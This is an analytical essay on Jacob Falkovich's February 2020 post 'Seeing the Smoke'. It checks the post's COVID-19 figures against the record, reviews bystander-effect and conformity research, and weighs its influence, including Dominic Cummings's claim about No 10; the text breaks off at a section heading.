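# "Seeing the Smoke": Jacob Falkovich's February 2020 argument for preparing for COVID-19 before it was socially acceptable

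## What the post argued, and what was known when it appeared

Jacob Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", a short essay about COVID-19, on his blog, Putanumonit, on 27 February 2020, about two weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic. It appeared on the forum LessWrong the next day. Falkovich wrote more about the people around him than about the virus. They had read the same news he had and were doing nothing. He thought they were waiting to feel that they could act on the danger without looking foolish to their peers, and he offered them that social permission.

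The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces Falkovich as a Russian-Israeli living in Brooklyn and "the only rationalist with an MBA". His LessWrong profile says he helps run the site's New York meetup, which places him in the rationalist community, a loose network around LessWrong and related blogs that tries to improve reasoning and has long discussed risks from AI. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces the community's writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a blog about cognitive biases, from which Eliezer Yudkowsky spun off LessWrong in 2009. Falkovich calls these people "Rationalist Twitter" and credits them with worrying early.

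### January and February 2020

Most of the dates in Falkovich's account of the outbreak are correct. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, as he says. The next day, WHO (2020) put the confirmed cases in China at 41 and thought limited spread between people was possible. WHO declared a global health emergency on 30 January, when China had 7,736 confirmed cases by the count that Make Medicines Affordable (2020) reproduces. Falkovich's growth rate for these weeks, 60% a day, is too high. Cases grew from 41 to 7,736 in sixteen days, or about 39% a day; at 60%, China would have had some 75,000 cases by the end of January.

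On 13 February the news site Vox ran an article about Silicon Valley's precautions, which Falkovich describes as mockery. Stanford Global Health (2020) gave a drier summary, in which local officials said the virus was contained for now but the tech industry was worried anyway. Hannah Smothers, in *Can Handshakes Spread Coronavirus*, wrote about a no-handshakes sign on the doors of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. She teased business leaders "with no medical expertise to speak of" and noted that the country had 14 confirmed cases. The Spectator's *Dispatches from the Nerd-Hack war* later called the Vox piece "rather snide". So people were ridiculed for taking precautions, at least if they were prominent.

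Many experts were alarmed by then. *Tell People Now that We Probably Can’t Stop the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020) appeared on 4 February on the website of Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought a global pandemic likely by 16 February, and six days later estimated that one could infect 40 to 70% of people, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus news* (2020). At about the same time, Lanard and Sandman (2020), in *Yes, it is past time to say “pandemic”*, complained that hardly any officials were telling the public how to prepare. Their advice included buying several weeks of food slowly, "so no one will accuse them of panic-buying", so they too expected that people who prepared would have to manage embarrassment.

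In the last week of February the warnings moved into the open:

- **24 February.** Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and the writer Mark Olshaker argued in the New York Times that containment had never been going to work. Their op-ed also ran as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Is the coronavirus outbreak a pandemic yet?* (2020). WHO announced the same day that the outbreak was not yet a pandemic, though it could become one, as a broadcast on Texas Public Radio reported.
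- **25 February.** Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told reporters that spread within the country was a question of when, no longer of if. In the transcript from CDC (2020), which bears the next day's date, she describes telling her children over breakfast to expect disruption, and says that "everyday people" should begin preparing. San Francisco declared a state of emergency that day without a single reported case in the Bay Area, according to Democracy Now!'s *CDC Warns of Severe Disruption to Daily Life in US*.
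- **26 February.** WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) showed more new cases outside China (459) than inside it (412). Axios' *Tech can't remember what to do in a down market* (2020) was already weighing up a recession set off by the virus.
- **28 February.** WHO raised its assessment of the global risk from high to very high, a day after Falkovich's post.

Falkovich reports that the stock market had fallen 7% that week. He wrote before the week was over, and according to a later review on LessWrong, the S&P 500 was about 13% below its February peak by the end of the week.

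### Permission in place of reasons

The essay on Putanumonit opens with the harms COVID-19 could cause you, from spoiled travel plans and disrupted supplies to illness and the death of an elderly relative. Falkovich then writes that the worst thing that could happen is that people see you doing something about the virus before you have permission. His claim is about what governs behaviour in the moment, since he can't mean that anyone would choose a bereavement over an awkward conversation. The embarrassment is near and certain, while the illness is weeks away and may never come.

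Falkovich then gives readers permission to study the symptoms, buy food, water, soap and medicine, perhaps get a blood oxygen monitor, and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He tells them to do all this before reading any further. He declines to supply more facts. He says that those who have followed the news can judge for themselves, and that those who have been watching their neighbours need only know that he has staked his reputation on being a "coronaprepper".

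This is consistent, since more evidence won't help people who lack permission to act. But it offers nothing to a reader who has looked at the evidence and isn't convinced. And a reader who stocks up because Falkovich did is still taking a cue from someone else, though from someone better placed. He seems comfortable with that. He bases his picture of the problem on a 1960s experiment in which people stayed seated in a room filling with smoke because the others looked calm, and people in that situation need somebody to stand up.

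### Lily pads and doubling times

Falkovich attributes part of the complacency to bad arithmetic. He borrows a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz meant to identify people who check their first intuition. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48; when did it cover half? The answer is day 47, though many people say day 24. On day 44 the pads cover a sixteenth of the lake, and on day 24 they cover about one part in 17 million.

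Falkovich says that cases outside China were doubling every five days. At that rate, they would double six times in thirty days, a 64-fold increase. The 3,664 cases that WHO reported outside China on the day of the post would become about 234,000 by 28 March.

| Date in 2020 | Confirmed cases outside China | Doubling time since previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 98 | | WHO, chronology |
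| 4 February | 176 | 5.9 days | WHO, chronology |
| 13 February | 447 | 6.7 days | WHO, report 24 |
| 18 February | 804 | 5.9 days | WHO, report 29 |
| 23 February | 1,769 | 4.4 days | WHO, report 34 |
| 27 February | 3,664 | 3.8 days | WHO, report 38 |
| 8 March | 24,727 | 3.6 days | WHO, report 48 |

Over the four weeks before the post, the average doubling time was 5.4 days, so his figure was about right. He was also right that the pace was picking up. The counts are rough because they include 705 people from one quarantined cruise ship, the Diamond Princess, and because they rise when laboratories test more people as well as when more people fall ill.

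Commenters on both copies of the essay objected that epidemics don't stay exponential, and one cited Ebola, which had grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off. They were right about the long run, because by the formula everyone on Earth would be infected in about 105 days. But Falkovich only needed it to hold for a few weeks, since his readers were deciding whether to buy groceries now or later.

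His sharpest passage criticizes journalists who responded to the outbreak by citing the flu's yearly death toll. The risk communication specialists Sandman and Lanard (2020) agreed with him. In an email of 26 February, in *Four COVID-19 Emails to Four Journalists*, they called the comparison obviously irrelevant because people feared what the new disease was about to do, not what it had done so far. They also blamed the media more for false reassurance than for sensationalism.

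### How deadly was it?

Falkovich wrote that the new disease had "20 times the mortality rate" of flu. Asked for his source in the comments, he said he had taken 2% for COVID-19 and 0.1% for seasonal flu from WHO. The 2% was a common figure that month, but it is a case fatality rate, which is deaths divided by confirmed cases. The infection fatality rate divides deaths by everyone infected, including people never tested, and nobody knew that number in February. An early case fatality rate makes a disease look deadlier than it is to the extent that mild infections are missed. It also makes the disease look milder while the epidemic is growing, because deaths lag infections by two to four weeks, as Falkovich pointed out.

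The fatality ratio was still unsettled. According to WHO's report of 27 February, 4.0% of confirmed patients in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had died (2,641 of 65,596), compared with 0.8% in the rest of China (106 of 13,034).

One reader on Putanumonit thought the Diamond Princess could settle the question of the death rate, because the number of infections on board was reasonably clear. He counted 706 infections among 3,711 people and 6 deaths, a rate of 0.85%. Someone replied that 8.5 times the flu rate was hardly reassuring, and that deaths had since risen to 10, for a rate of 1.25% (10 out of 706 is actually 1.4%). A cruise ship also carries a larger share of old people than a city does, which raises its death rate. Commenters on LessWrong had a similar argument. One recalled that early estimates for the 2009 swine flu had been far too high, and another answered that the better COVID-19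 estimates already allowed for mild cases.

A month later, in a peer-reviewed analysis in The Lancet Infectious Diseases, Verity and colleagues estimated the infection fatality rate in China at 0.66%. That is closer to the reader's 0.85% than to Falkovich's 2%, and it makes the disease six or seven times as deadly as his figure for flu, rather than twenty times. He overstated the danger by a factor of about three. The case for preparing is still strong at the lower rate. If 40% of people were infected, the low end of Lipsitch's range, about 26 in every 10,000 people would die.

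### Social reality and physical reality

Falkovich writes that human intuition is poor at exponential growth and very good at not looking weird. His main claim is that the wish not to look weird overrides most incentives. This would explain why professionals did nothing, even though traders and health reporters can calculate exponential growth. In his account, journalists would rather miss the story of the decade than write something alarmist, and traders would rather forgo billions than look weird. He contrasts social reality, what a group treats as normal and accepted, with physical reality, which determines outcomes whatever people think. The two usually agree closely enough that following the group works.

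Falkovich proposes finding people who can tell them apart with one question, whether they would try chewing a handful of coffee beans if somebody recommended it. The question is a joke with a point, but the point is muddled, because a person who says yes may be judging the beans on their merits or may just do what people suggest.

The larger difficulty is that Falkovich's own story contains a second possible explanation besides embarrassment, which is deference to the markets. On 17 February Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Falkovich says most people who answered thought the markets should be panicking and were not, but trusted the markets over themselves. Share prices pool the judgement of many people with money at stake, so deferring to them is a reasonable habit, though it gave a bad answer here. An Australian reader described doing this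 in the comments, having assumed that "if the markets weren't worried I shouldn't be worried". The essay gives no way to tell the two motives apart. For officials, Sandman and Lanard stress a third possible motive, the fear of frightening the public.

### What he did, and what he asked for

Falkovich's own preparations were modest. He sold 10% of his stocks (a later section discusses whether that shows skill), bought a month of necessities so that he could work from home, and held off booking flights for a trip in April. He put the price of a month of dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. On the day of the post, Leonard Marcus of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health was recommending two to three weeks of food and medicine, so Falkovich's advice was close to mainstream. He also bought some respirators, which he said had since sold out or quadrupled in price. Three days before the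 post, Osterholm and Olshaker had asked that the limited stock of N-95 masks go to health workers first. Some early preparation therefore left less for other people, and making it socially acceptable would not change that.

Falkovich says he wants to be the first to get up, for readers who would sit in the smoke until somebody else did. He also wants readers who feel sure they would have left the room at once to ask how much research and preparation they have actually done. Two days earlier, Messonnier had already told families to prepare, so the post mainly offered social permission from someone its readers knew. At least one reader, Raymond Arnold, took it that way. Arnold, who as "Raemon" picked the essay for LessWrong's curated list, wrote under Falkovich (2020), *Seeing the Smoke*, that his takeaway was less that he should worry than that he had social permission to.

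Falkovich claims no expertise in viruses, supply chains or prepping, and no inside information. He says he minds looking foolish a bit less than others and trusts his own judgement a bit more. He calls COVID-19 an exam for rationalists and hands in his answer early "for reality to grade", rather than waiting two months to see how bad the American outbreak became.

Falkovich gave no probability, however, and didn't say what result would count as failing. One LessWrong commenter cited a 19% chance, from the forecasting site Metaculus, that the virus would spread to billions of people. At those odds, buying $100 of groceries is sensible, even though they will probably turn out to be unnecessary. A reader on Putanumonit wrote that basic preparation was obviously correct, but that Falkovich was also "extremely likely" to look foolish for it in six months.

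## Why people in a group ignore smoke

Falkovich's title comes from an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, two psychologists in New York. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university and sat them in a waiting room with a questionnaire. As the students wrote, white smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through one-way glass and ended the trial after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke. By then it was thick enough to obscure vision.

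Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each waited with two actors who had instructions to look at the smoke, shrug and go back to their forms, and one of the ten reported it. Another 24 waited in groups of three with no actors, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups.

If students in groups of three had each behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38% of groups, about half the 75% rate for students who were alone.

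Falkovich's summary gets the pattern right but some details wrong. He writes that people sit there for 20 minutes, over three times as long as the 1968 trials lasted. He also says that lone people get out of the room, but Latané and Darley counted people who reported the smoke, which takes less nerve than fleeing. His "almost everyone will stay put" fits the students who sat with actors. The groups of three without actors are the better comparison for February 2020, because nobody had told Falkovich's neighbours to look calm.

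### Later experiments

The general finding that people are slower to act when others are present has held up well. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups.

Most of that research is about helping a victim, though. Bystanders can leave the helping to others who are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This explains less about why people ignore smoke that threatens everyone in the room, and very little about why they don't stock up on groceries, since a neighbour's shopping doesn't supply their own household. Experiments on evacuation are closer to Falkovich's case.

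In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), Kinateder and Warren set off a fire alarm while each of 150 participants was judging whether pairs of pictures matched. Half the participants were in a real laboratory and half were in a virtual copy of it. Each was either alone or beside an actor, who either walked out or glanced at the alarm and carried on. Across both settings, 38 of 50 people left when the actor left, 26 of 50 left when they were alone, and 9 of 50 left when the actor stayed. The passive actor had less effect in virtual reality, so the real-room results are the fairer comparison with the 1968 smoke experiment.

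| Company | Latané and Darley: smoke reported | Kinateder and Warren, real room: person left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 people | 17 of 25 |
| Passive actors (two in 1968, one in 2016) | 1 of 10 people | 3 of 25 |
| Two other real participants | 3 of 8 groups | not tested |
| An actor who walks out | not tested | 23 of 25 |

The effect shrinks when the danger is plain. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) found that people alone gave more help than people in company when an emergency looked mild, and about as much when it looked dangerous. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in situations that people perceived as dangerous. The paper suggests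 that this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. It found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies in general, and none or a reversed one only in certain cases, so *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* overstates the result by citing it as evidence that the effect doesn't hold in dangerous emergencies at all.

The evidence from real violence is more encouraging. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. The crowds were large enough that somebody usually acted, even though most people did nothing. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

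A fight in the street is hard to misread, but most Americans in February 2020 could see nothing wrong from their windows. On this evidence, other people's calm should have influenced them strongly at first, and less once hospitals began to fill. However, the 2011 meta-analysis also found a smaller effect when the bystanders weren't strangers, and people deciding whether to stock up were mostly watching friends and colleagues.

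### What keeps people in their seats

When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who hadn't reported the smoke, all of them said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had let in smog to imitate a city. Two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire accurately, and this didn't bother them. Almost all the students said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. The results contradict this, because the experimenters varied whether students had company, and those who did were less likely to report the smoke.

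The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person privately has doubts but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because the others are doing the same, everyone sees calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong. Latané and Darley preferred a similar explanation, that people don't see the smoke as a possible danger because those around them seem relaxed.

Fear of looking afraid is a different mechanism, although the two can work together. A person suspects a fire but stays put to avoid embarrassment. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts who wrote a long critique of how people use this experiment, calls this "fear shame". It is the closest mechanism to what Falkovich describes. Grace cites a filmed rerun in which a woman sitting among actors said afterwards that she had been looking for the slightest reaction from somebody and "kind of needed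 prodding."

People may also stay put for reasons that have little to do with fear. Grace finds it similarly hard to do things in front of people that wouldn't make anyone look frightened, such as wearing a cape, or leaving a room full of people filling in questionnaires because hundred-dollar bills are falling outside the window. She suggests that getting up can also seem like a request for the others to follow, which is humiliating if they don't. This could be tested by having someone announce "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious", which admits fear but doesn't ask anyone to come along. The announcement should make leaving harder if the obstacle is embarrassment about fear, and easier if it is the implied request. Grace guesses it would make leaving easier.

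The people who stay may instead be reasoning well, since other people's calm is evidence that there is no fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoke like this means a fire one time in ten, and that a person stays calm 90% of the time when there is no fire but only 25% of the time when there is one. Seeing two calm companions should then lower your estimate of the chance of fire from 10% to under 1%. But if people hide their alarm, so that they look calm 80% of the time even in a fire, seeing two calm companions should only lower it to 8%. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but your estimate will be too low if you don't realise how often people hide their alarm. Pluralistic ignorance results when everyone in the room makes that mistake.

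Researchers haven't settled how much each of these contributes. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of fire research, says that passive companions may lower the risk a person perceives or lead the person to ignore their own assessment of it, and calls for more studies. Kinateder and Warren's participants rated the risk, and their ratings didn't differ reliably with what the actor did or help predict who left. This suggests that the actor influenced people more through social pressure than by changing how risky they thought the situation was. The evidence is weak, because participants gave the ratings after the experiment was over, and it conflicts with what the students said in 1968.

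The difference matters for Falkovich's essay because he deliberately left out the evidence needed to persuade people who had taken others' calm as a sign of safety. He instead showed readers who were embarrassed to act that they were not alone.

### Whether the group is wrong

Grace points out that the experiment shows that groups and individuals behaved differently, but not which of them reacted correctly. Most people who retell it assume that the lone students did. Perhaps people on their own are jumpy, check things they needn't check, and calm down to a sensible level in company, since there was no fire in the experiment. Experimenters can't put people in real danger, so studies like this can show what groups do in real danger only to the extent that the participants were fooled.

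She finds the result with the actors especially unimpressive. If people normally share information and partly defer to each other, anyone will misjudge the situation when two of the three people in the room are lying. She also notes that people often worry about starting a panic, which would be odd if groups always erred towards calm. When she polled her Twitter followers, a decent fraction said they more often felt pressure to be cautious than not to be.

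An earlier experiment by Darley and Latané is also evidence that embarrassment isn't the only cause. Participants sat in separate rooms and heard someone have a seizure over an intercom. Those who believed that four others were listening were much less likely to help, although the others couldn't see whether they did. Diffusion of responsibility explains this better than fear of looking foolish does, and Grace is reluctant to use different theories to explain two such similar results.

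Grace is right that the difference between groups and individuals can't by itself show who is mistaken. But comparing the consequences of speaking up and keeping quiet shows that the groups were too passive, whatever the cause. Reporting the smoke meant a short walk and perhaps a moment's awkwardness, while keeping quiet about a real fire could have killed three people, so a small chance of fire was enough to justify getting up. Even a student who was sure it was steam had reason to mention that the waiting room was filling with it. The groups of three included nobody planted by the experimenters, yet five of the eight groups sat there for six minutes without reporting the smoke. The same reasoning supported buying a hundred dollars' worth of groceries in February 2020, without assuming that embarrassment held people back. Grace herself ends up thinking that the pressures against showing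 fear are somewhat stronger overall than the pressures to show it.

### One person gets up

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s are the best evidence on what a single dissenter can do. Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But Asch sat each student with a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer on most rounds, and on those rounds the students went along with the actors about a third of the time. When Asch told one actor to give the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. Errors also fell when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer. So a dissenter doesn't have to be right to weaken a group's influence, and Falkovich could have had this effect even though his mortality figure was too high. But Asch's students could see the right answer for themselves once someone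 broke the unanimity, while a reader in 2020 still had to work out how dangerous the virus was.

A dissenter can also create common knowledge, something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Three people may each notice smoke without being sure that the other two have noticed it or would understand why someone was leaving. Once one of them says "that's smoke" out loud, they all know that the others know. Someone who quietly stocks up at home doesn't create common knowledge, but an essay with public comments does to some extent, because its readers can see one another react.

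In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people in a smoky room each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 leaves unprompted. The person with threshold 1 then follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are outside.

If the second person's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first person still leaves, but everyone else needs to see at least two people go, so nobody follows. One person is outside and 99 remain in the smoke. The two crowds are almost identical, but anyone judging them by their behaviour would call the first alert and the second complacent.

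Now suppose an outsider also walks out where everyone can see. With the person whose threshold is 0, two people are outside, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2 to follow. That makes four, so the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 go next, and the process continues until all 100 have left again. Falkovich claimed the outsider's role when he offered to be the one who gets up.

The outcome depends on the exact thresholds. If both people with a threshold of 2 had needed to see three people go instead, it would have taken two outsiders to empty the room. The model also ignores whether there is a fire. The same sequence would empty the room over burnt toast, or clear a supermarket of toilet paper, so a dissenter who starts a cascade has shown only that people were ready to follow.

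In the comments, one reader used Asch to dispute Falkovich's claim that rationality teaches the skill of seeing the smoke and reacting. The reader argued that this took only simple maths and research, no different from anything in school. He thought the rationalist community's real contribution was to provide fellow dissenters, so that "being weird no longer is weird". If so, its members needed social permission as much as anyone else and got it from one another.

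Falkovich's chronology supports this. By his account, rationalists on Twitter were discussing supply chains in January, and several were preparing for a pandemic in early February. He sold a tenth of his stocks and bought his beans only after Yudkowsky's question on 17 February. Plenty of people he respected were already preparing by then, so his threshold was well above zero. The stock sale is harder to explain this way, because most of the people who answered Yudkowsky had decided to trust the markets.

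## Whether the post was early and right, and what it was used to show

When LessWrong's users reviewed the site's best posts of 2020, a user called DirectedEvolution checked how far ahead of the news Falkovich had been. The reviewer searched the New York Times for February articles that mentioned the virus and wrote up the results under Falkovich's post.

| February 2020 | Articles | Articles per day |
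|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 85 | 12 |
| 8–15 | 85 | 11 |
| 16–22 | 65 | 9 |
| 23–27 | 108 | 22 |

The reviewer thought only two of the 85 articles from the first week mattered in hindsight. One covered the dispute over whether people without symptoms could have the virus, and the other reported that it looked "increasingly like a pandemic". Most of the rest were case counts, border closures and human-interest stories. By the last week of the month, the paper was telling readers in many articles to expect a pandemic and school closures. The reviewer concluded that the post was "approximately in step" with the paper that week, and that Falkovich was not so much seeing the smoke as "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke".

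The count is rough. For mid-February the reviewer cites "80 million sick, 1.7 million dead", roughly the worldwide totals in late December 2020, so the search probably returned a page that the paper had updated since. But the reviewer's verdict is consistent with the public warnings made the week of the post, including Messonnier's briefing and the Osterholm op-ed. The press was already covering the threat when Falkovich wrote, though he was about two weeks ahead of the shoppers who emptied American supermarkets.

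### The stock sale

The reviewer was more impressed by Falkovich's sale of a tenth of his stocks, calling it "a convincing story of Jacob finding alpha in an inefficient market". Alpha is a return above the market's.

The review dates the S&P 500's peak to 9 February and its low to 15 March. Both days were Sundays, when the exchange is closed, so the reviewer was probably reading weekly figures labelled with the first day of each week. The index had its highest close on 19 February and its lowest, 34% down, on 23 March. American markets were also closed on 17 February, the day Falkovich gives for his decision. If he sold the next morning, he got out a day before the peak, which is better timing than the review's dates imply.

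The sale was small, though. Selling a tenth of a portfolio before a 34% fall saves at most 3.4% of the portfolio's value, and only if the seller buys back at the bottom. The index passed its February peak again on 18 August, so anyone who stayed out much longer would have done better not to sell.

One good trade is weak evidence of skill. Falkovich said he hadn't made an active trade in ten years, so he wasn't picking his best result from many bets. But people talk about the trades that worked. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, knew "a bunch of people" who had sold or bet against stocks. In his post *Coronavirus* (2 March 2020), Alexander congratulated Falkovich and another LessWrong user, Wei Dai, on their profits and warned that copying them at that point looked like buying high and selling low. Stock prices fell by about another quarter over the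 next three weeks.

Falkovich's later record is mixed. In December 2020 he predicted a large wave of infections from a new variant and, by his own account, underestimated the vaccines. He thinks the post's main effect may have been to get people into an options trade that lost all the money they put in. One reader replied that he had made money on the trade by selling early.

### What forecasters expected

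Professional forecasters also underestimated the outbreak. Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) reports that on 20 February the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of 200,000 or more cases a month later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identifies superforecasters by their record of accurate predictions. WHO counted about 234,000 cases on 20 March.

Falkovich's rule of thumb would also have given too low a number. There were about 1,100 confirmed cases outside China on 20 February. If they had doubled every five days, they would have reached 60,000 by 20 March, and China's 81,000 would have brought the total to about 141,000. Doubling every 3.6 days, the pace of early March, would have brought the total to about 367,000. It was reasonable to think 200,000 unlikely, but putting the chance at 3% was overconfident, because modestly faster growth was enough to reach that total.

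Alexander concludes that predicting the pandemic in mid-February was hard, and gives himself a B-minus. He thinks the people who did well estimated much the same probabilities as everyone else but reacted to them more sensibly. His best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but might be, then wrote an article urging people to buy food and supplies. Her advice was right even though her forecast was wrong. Falkovich's post is also easier to judge as advice than as a forecast.

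### Number 10

Alexander's post of 2 March referred readers to "Seeing the Smoke" for the reasons to prepare. LessWrong curated Falkovich's post, although Arnold thought its aim to persuade put it "on the edge" of what was reasonable to curate. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in early 2020, tweeted that Falkovich's post and Alexander's "helped me and some others in no10 realise we were going terribly wrong".

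*Monastery and Throne* (Falkovich and Speyer), a speech adapted from one of Falkovich's essays, dates the tweet to 20 March. UnHerd's *Dominic Cummings can't read the room*, published in May 2021, places it in "March this year", so the year was 2021 and Cummings was describing events from a year earlier. In his *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (2023), he warns that later discussion had laid "layers" over his memories of 2020, so he couldn't always distinguish what he remembered from what he had since learned.

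Cummings's testimony to MPs, in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021), makes the tweet plausible but suggests that the posts played only a small part. He said that "very smart people" began warning him around 25 February, two days before Falkovich posted, and told him they were buying supplies. On 5 March he still didn't tell Johnson that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, was wrong. Two days later Marc Warner, who was building a data system for the health service, told him that the official plan "could easily be mad". Cummings pressed for faster action on the night of 11 March, and on the 14th he and his colleagues told Johnson that the country would have to lock down. He credited Warner, the mathematician Tim Gowers and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind with giving him the confidence to say so, because they could follow the models and he couldn't.

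If the posts showed Cummings that something was wrong, he still took more than a week to act. He told the MPs he was frightened of overturning the official plan: "what if I'm wrong?" Officials were telling him that suppressing the virus in spring would bring a far worse wave in winter. His fear differs from the one Falkovich describes, because an adviser who worries about causing a disaster needs better evidence rather than social permission.

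Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025 in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. She calls February 2020 "a lost month", which supports Cummings's view that the government was going wrong. But she attributes the lockdown of 23 March to "clear and compelling advice" that all four of the UK's governments had received by mid-March, and Cummings worked for only one of them.

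She also reports that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. On that estimate, even a day gained could have saved thousands of lives, so a small influence on Cummings might have mattered a great deal. But *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, an essay on a University of Edinburgh mathematics site, argues that the situation in mid-March was less dramatic than Cummings was telling Johnson.

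Falkovich responded to the tweet in a 2021 essay, "Monastery and Throne". He estimated that the post had saved several lives, even without counting any influence on Cummings, if 1% of its 20,000 first-week readers avoided infection because of it. Two hundred infections at a fatality rate of 0.66% would mean one or two deaths, so "several" depends on also counting deaths among the people those readers would have gone on to infect. He didn't know whether he deserved credit for the lockdown, or whether it had been the right decision.

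### Adequacy and modesty

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) had already given the rationalist community terms for this kind of failure. He calls a society adequate on some problem if its institutions reliably take the good actions available to them. Adequacy differs from efficiency, which means that you can't predict which way a market price will move. A health system can leave obvious improvements undone for decades, often because the people who could make them would gain nothing by it, while outsiders who notice have no way to profit.

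Yudkowsky's example is winter depression, which doctors treat with light boxes. When a light box didn't help his wife, he looked for studies that had tried far more light, found none, and filled their home with bulbs, which worked. He uses this to argue against epistemic modesty, the policy of deferring to experts, markets or the majority over your own reading of the evidence. If institutions are sometimes inadequate, the fact that no expert recommends something is only weak evidence against it.

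Early COVID fits the book's argument unevenly. The book singles out the short-term prices of heavily traded stocks as the area where an amateur should least expect to beat the crowd, and Falkovich beat it there. The failure of American testing fits much better, because hospitals already had everything they needed for a better result. As Alexander described it on 2 March, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped hospitals from using their own coronavirus tests, and the official CDC kit had a faulty component. Most hospitals had a replacement in stock but weren't allowed to use it. The CDC then rationed tests to people who had been to China or had been in contact with someone who had, and took four days to approve a test for a Californian patient who met neither condition.

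Falkovich offers a broader explanation in "Monastery and Throne". He says people go to the CDC or the New York Times to stay in agreement with their peers, not to learn the truth about physical reality, and that institutions exist to coordinate social reality. On this view, the CDC's job is to tell other institutions which policies they can adopt without getting blamed. He guesses that most people spend 99.9% of their time in social reality and that he spends about 97%.

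He made these numbers up, and they're hard to believe of people who build staircases or drive lorries. The claim about blame is more useful, because it explains why a school or an employer might wait for official guidance even when its managers are worried. But it can't fully explain the CDC's behaviour, given Messonnier's briefing.

Falkovich is also wary of concluding that rationalists should be in charge. He compares them to monks, who can report what they observe to the ruler but shouldn't want to rule. In June 2020 he published calculations showing that small gatherings of friends were safe. People who had "hailed my genius in February", when they wanted permission to start worrying, called him irresponsible because they didn't want permission to stop.

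### Which experts?

Other writers drew a stronger lesson. The finance writer Byrne Hobart, whom Falkovich quotes, wrote about how rationalists got COVID "right and early". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, told a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was the greater risk. By late March both of the friend's parents had the virus. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, Aaronson answers an article that urged people to listen only to authoritative sources such as the CDC. He calls this advice the "diametric opposite" of what the previous two months had taught, and lists people he should have listened to, including Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Bill Gates. In an update the next day he said he had lost faith in official pronouncements and gained faith in his ability to recognise individuals with good judgement, expert or not.

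The social psychologist David DeSteno had given the opposite advice in the New York Times in February. He argued that when people lack the facts, thinking harder about a danger only gives their feelings more influence, so they should trust the experts. DirectedEvolution thought the Times's own coverage showed he was wrong, since it quoted credible-sounding authorities who contradicted one another and left readers to choose between them.

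In *experts shmexperts* (2020), Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, compared the tweets that Imperial College's epidemic institute and Hanson posted from 1 January to 14 February. Imperial was tweeting about the virus before Hanson mentioned it, and by 25 January had estimated that each case led to 2.6 others. Hanson saw early in February that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in Hanson's tweets up to the 13th that the experts hadn't already provided. Barak had planned a larger comparison but, out of what he calls laziness, covered only one source on each side. He also quotes 2019 warnings, from WHO and others, of a respiratory pandemic much like this one.

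DeSteno's rule fails when experts disagree or when they agree on a mistake. An American deciding in late February whether to buy groceries would have got the same answer from Messonnier and Falkovich. In Britain, according to Cummings, public health experts were "overwhelmingly hostile to lockdown" in February and March, and most supported it only after it had happened. Aaronson's revised rule, to find individuals whose reasoning you can follow, works in both cases, but only if you can recognise good judgement beforehand.

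### One alarm among many

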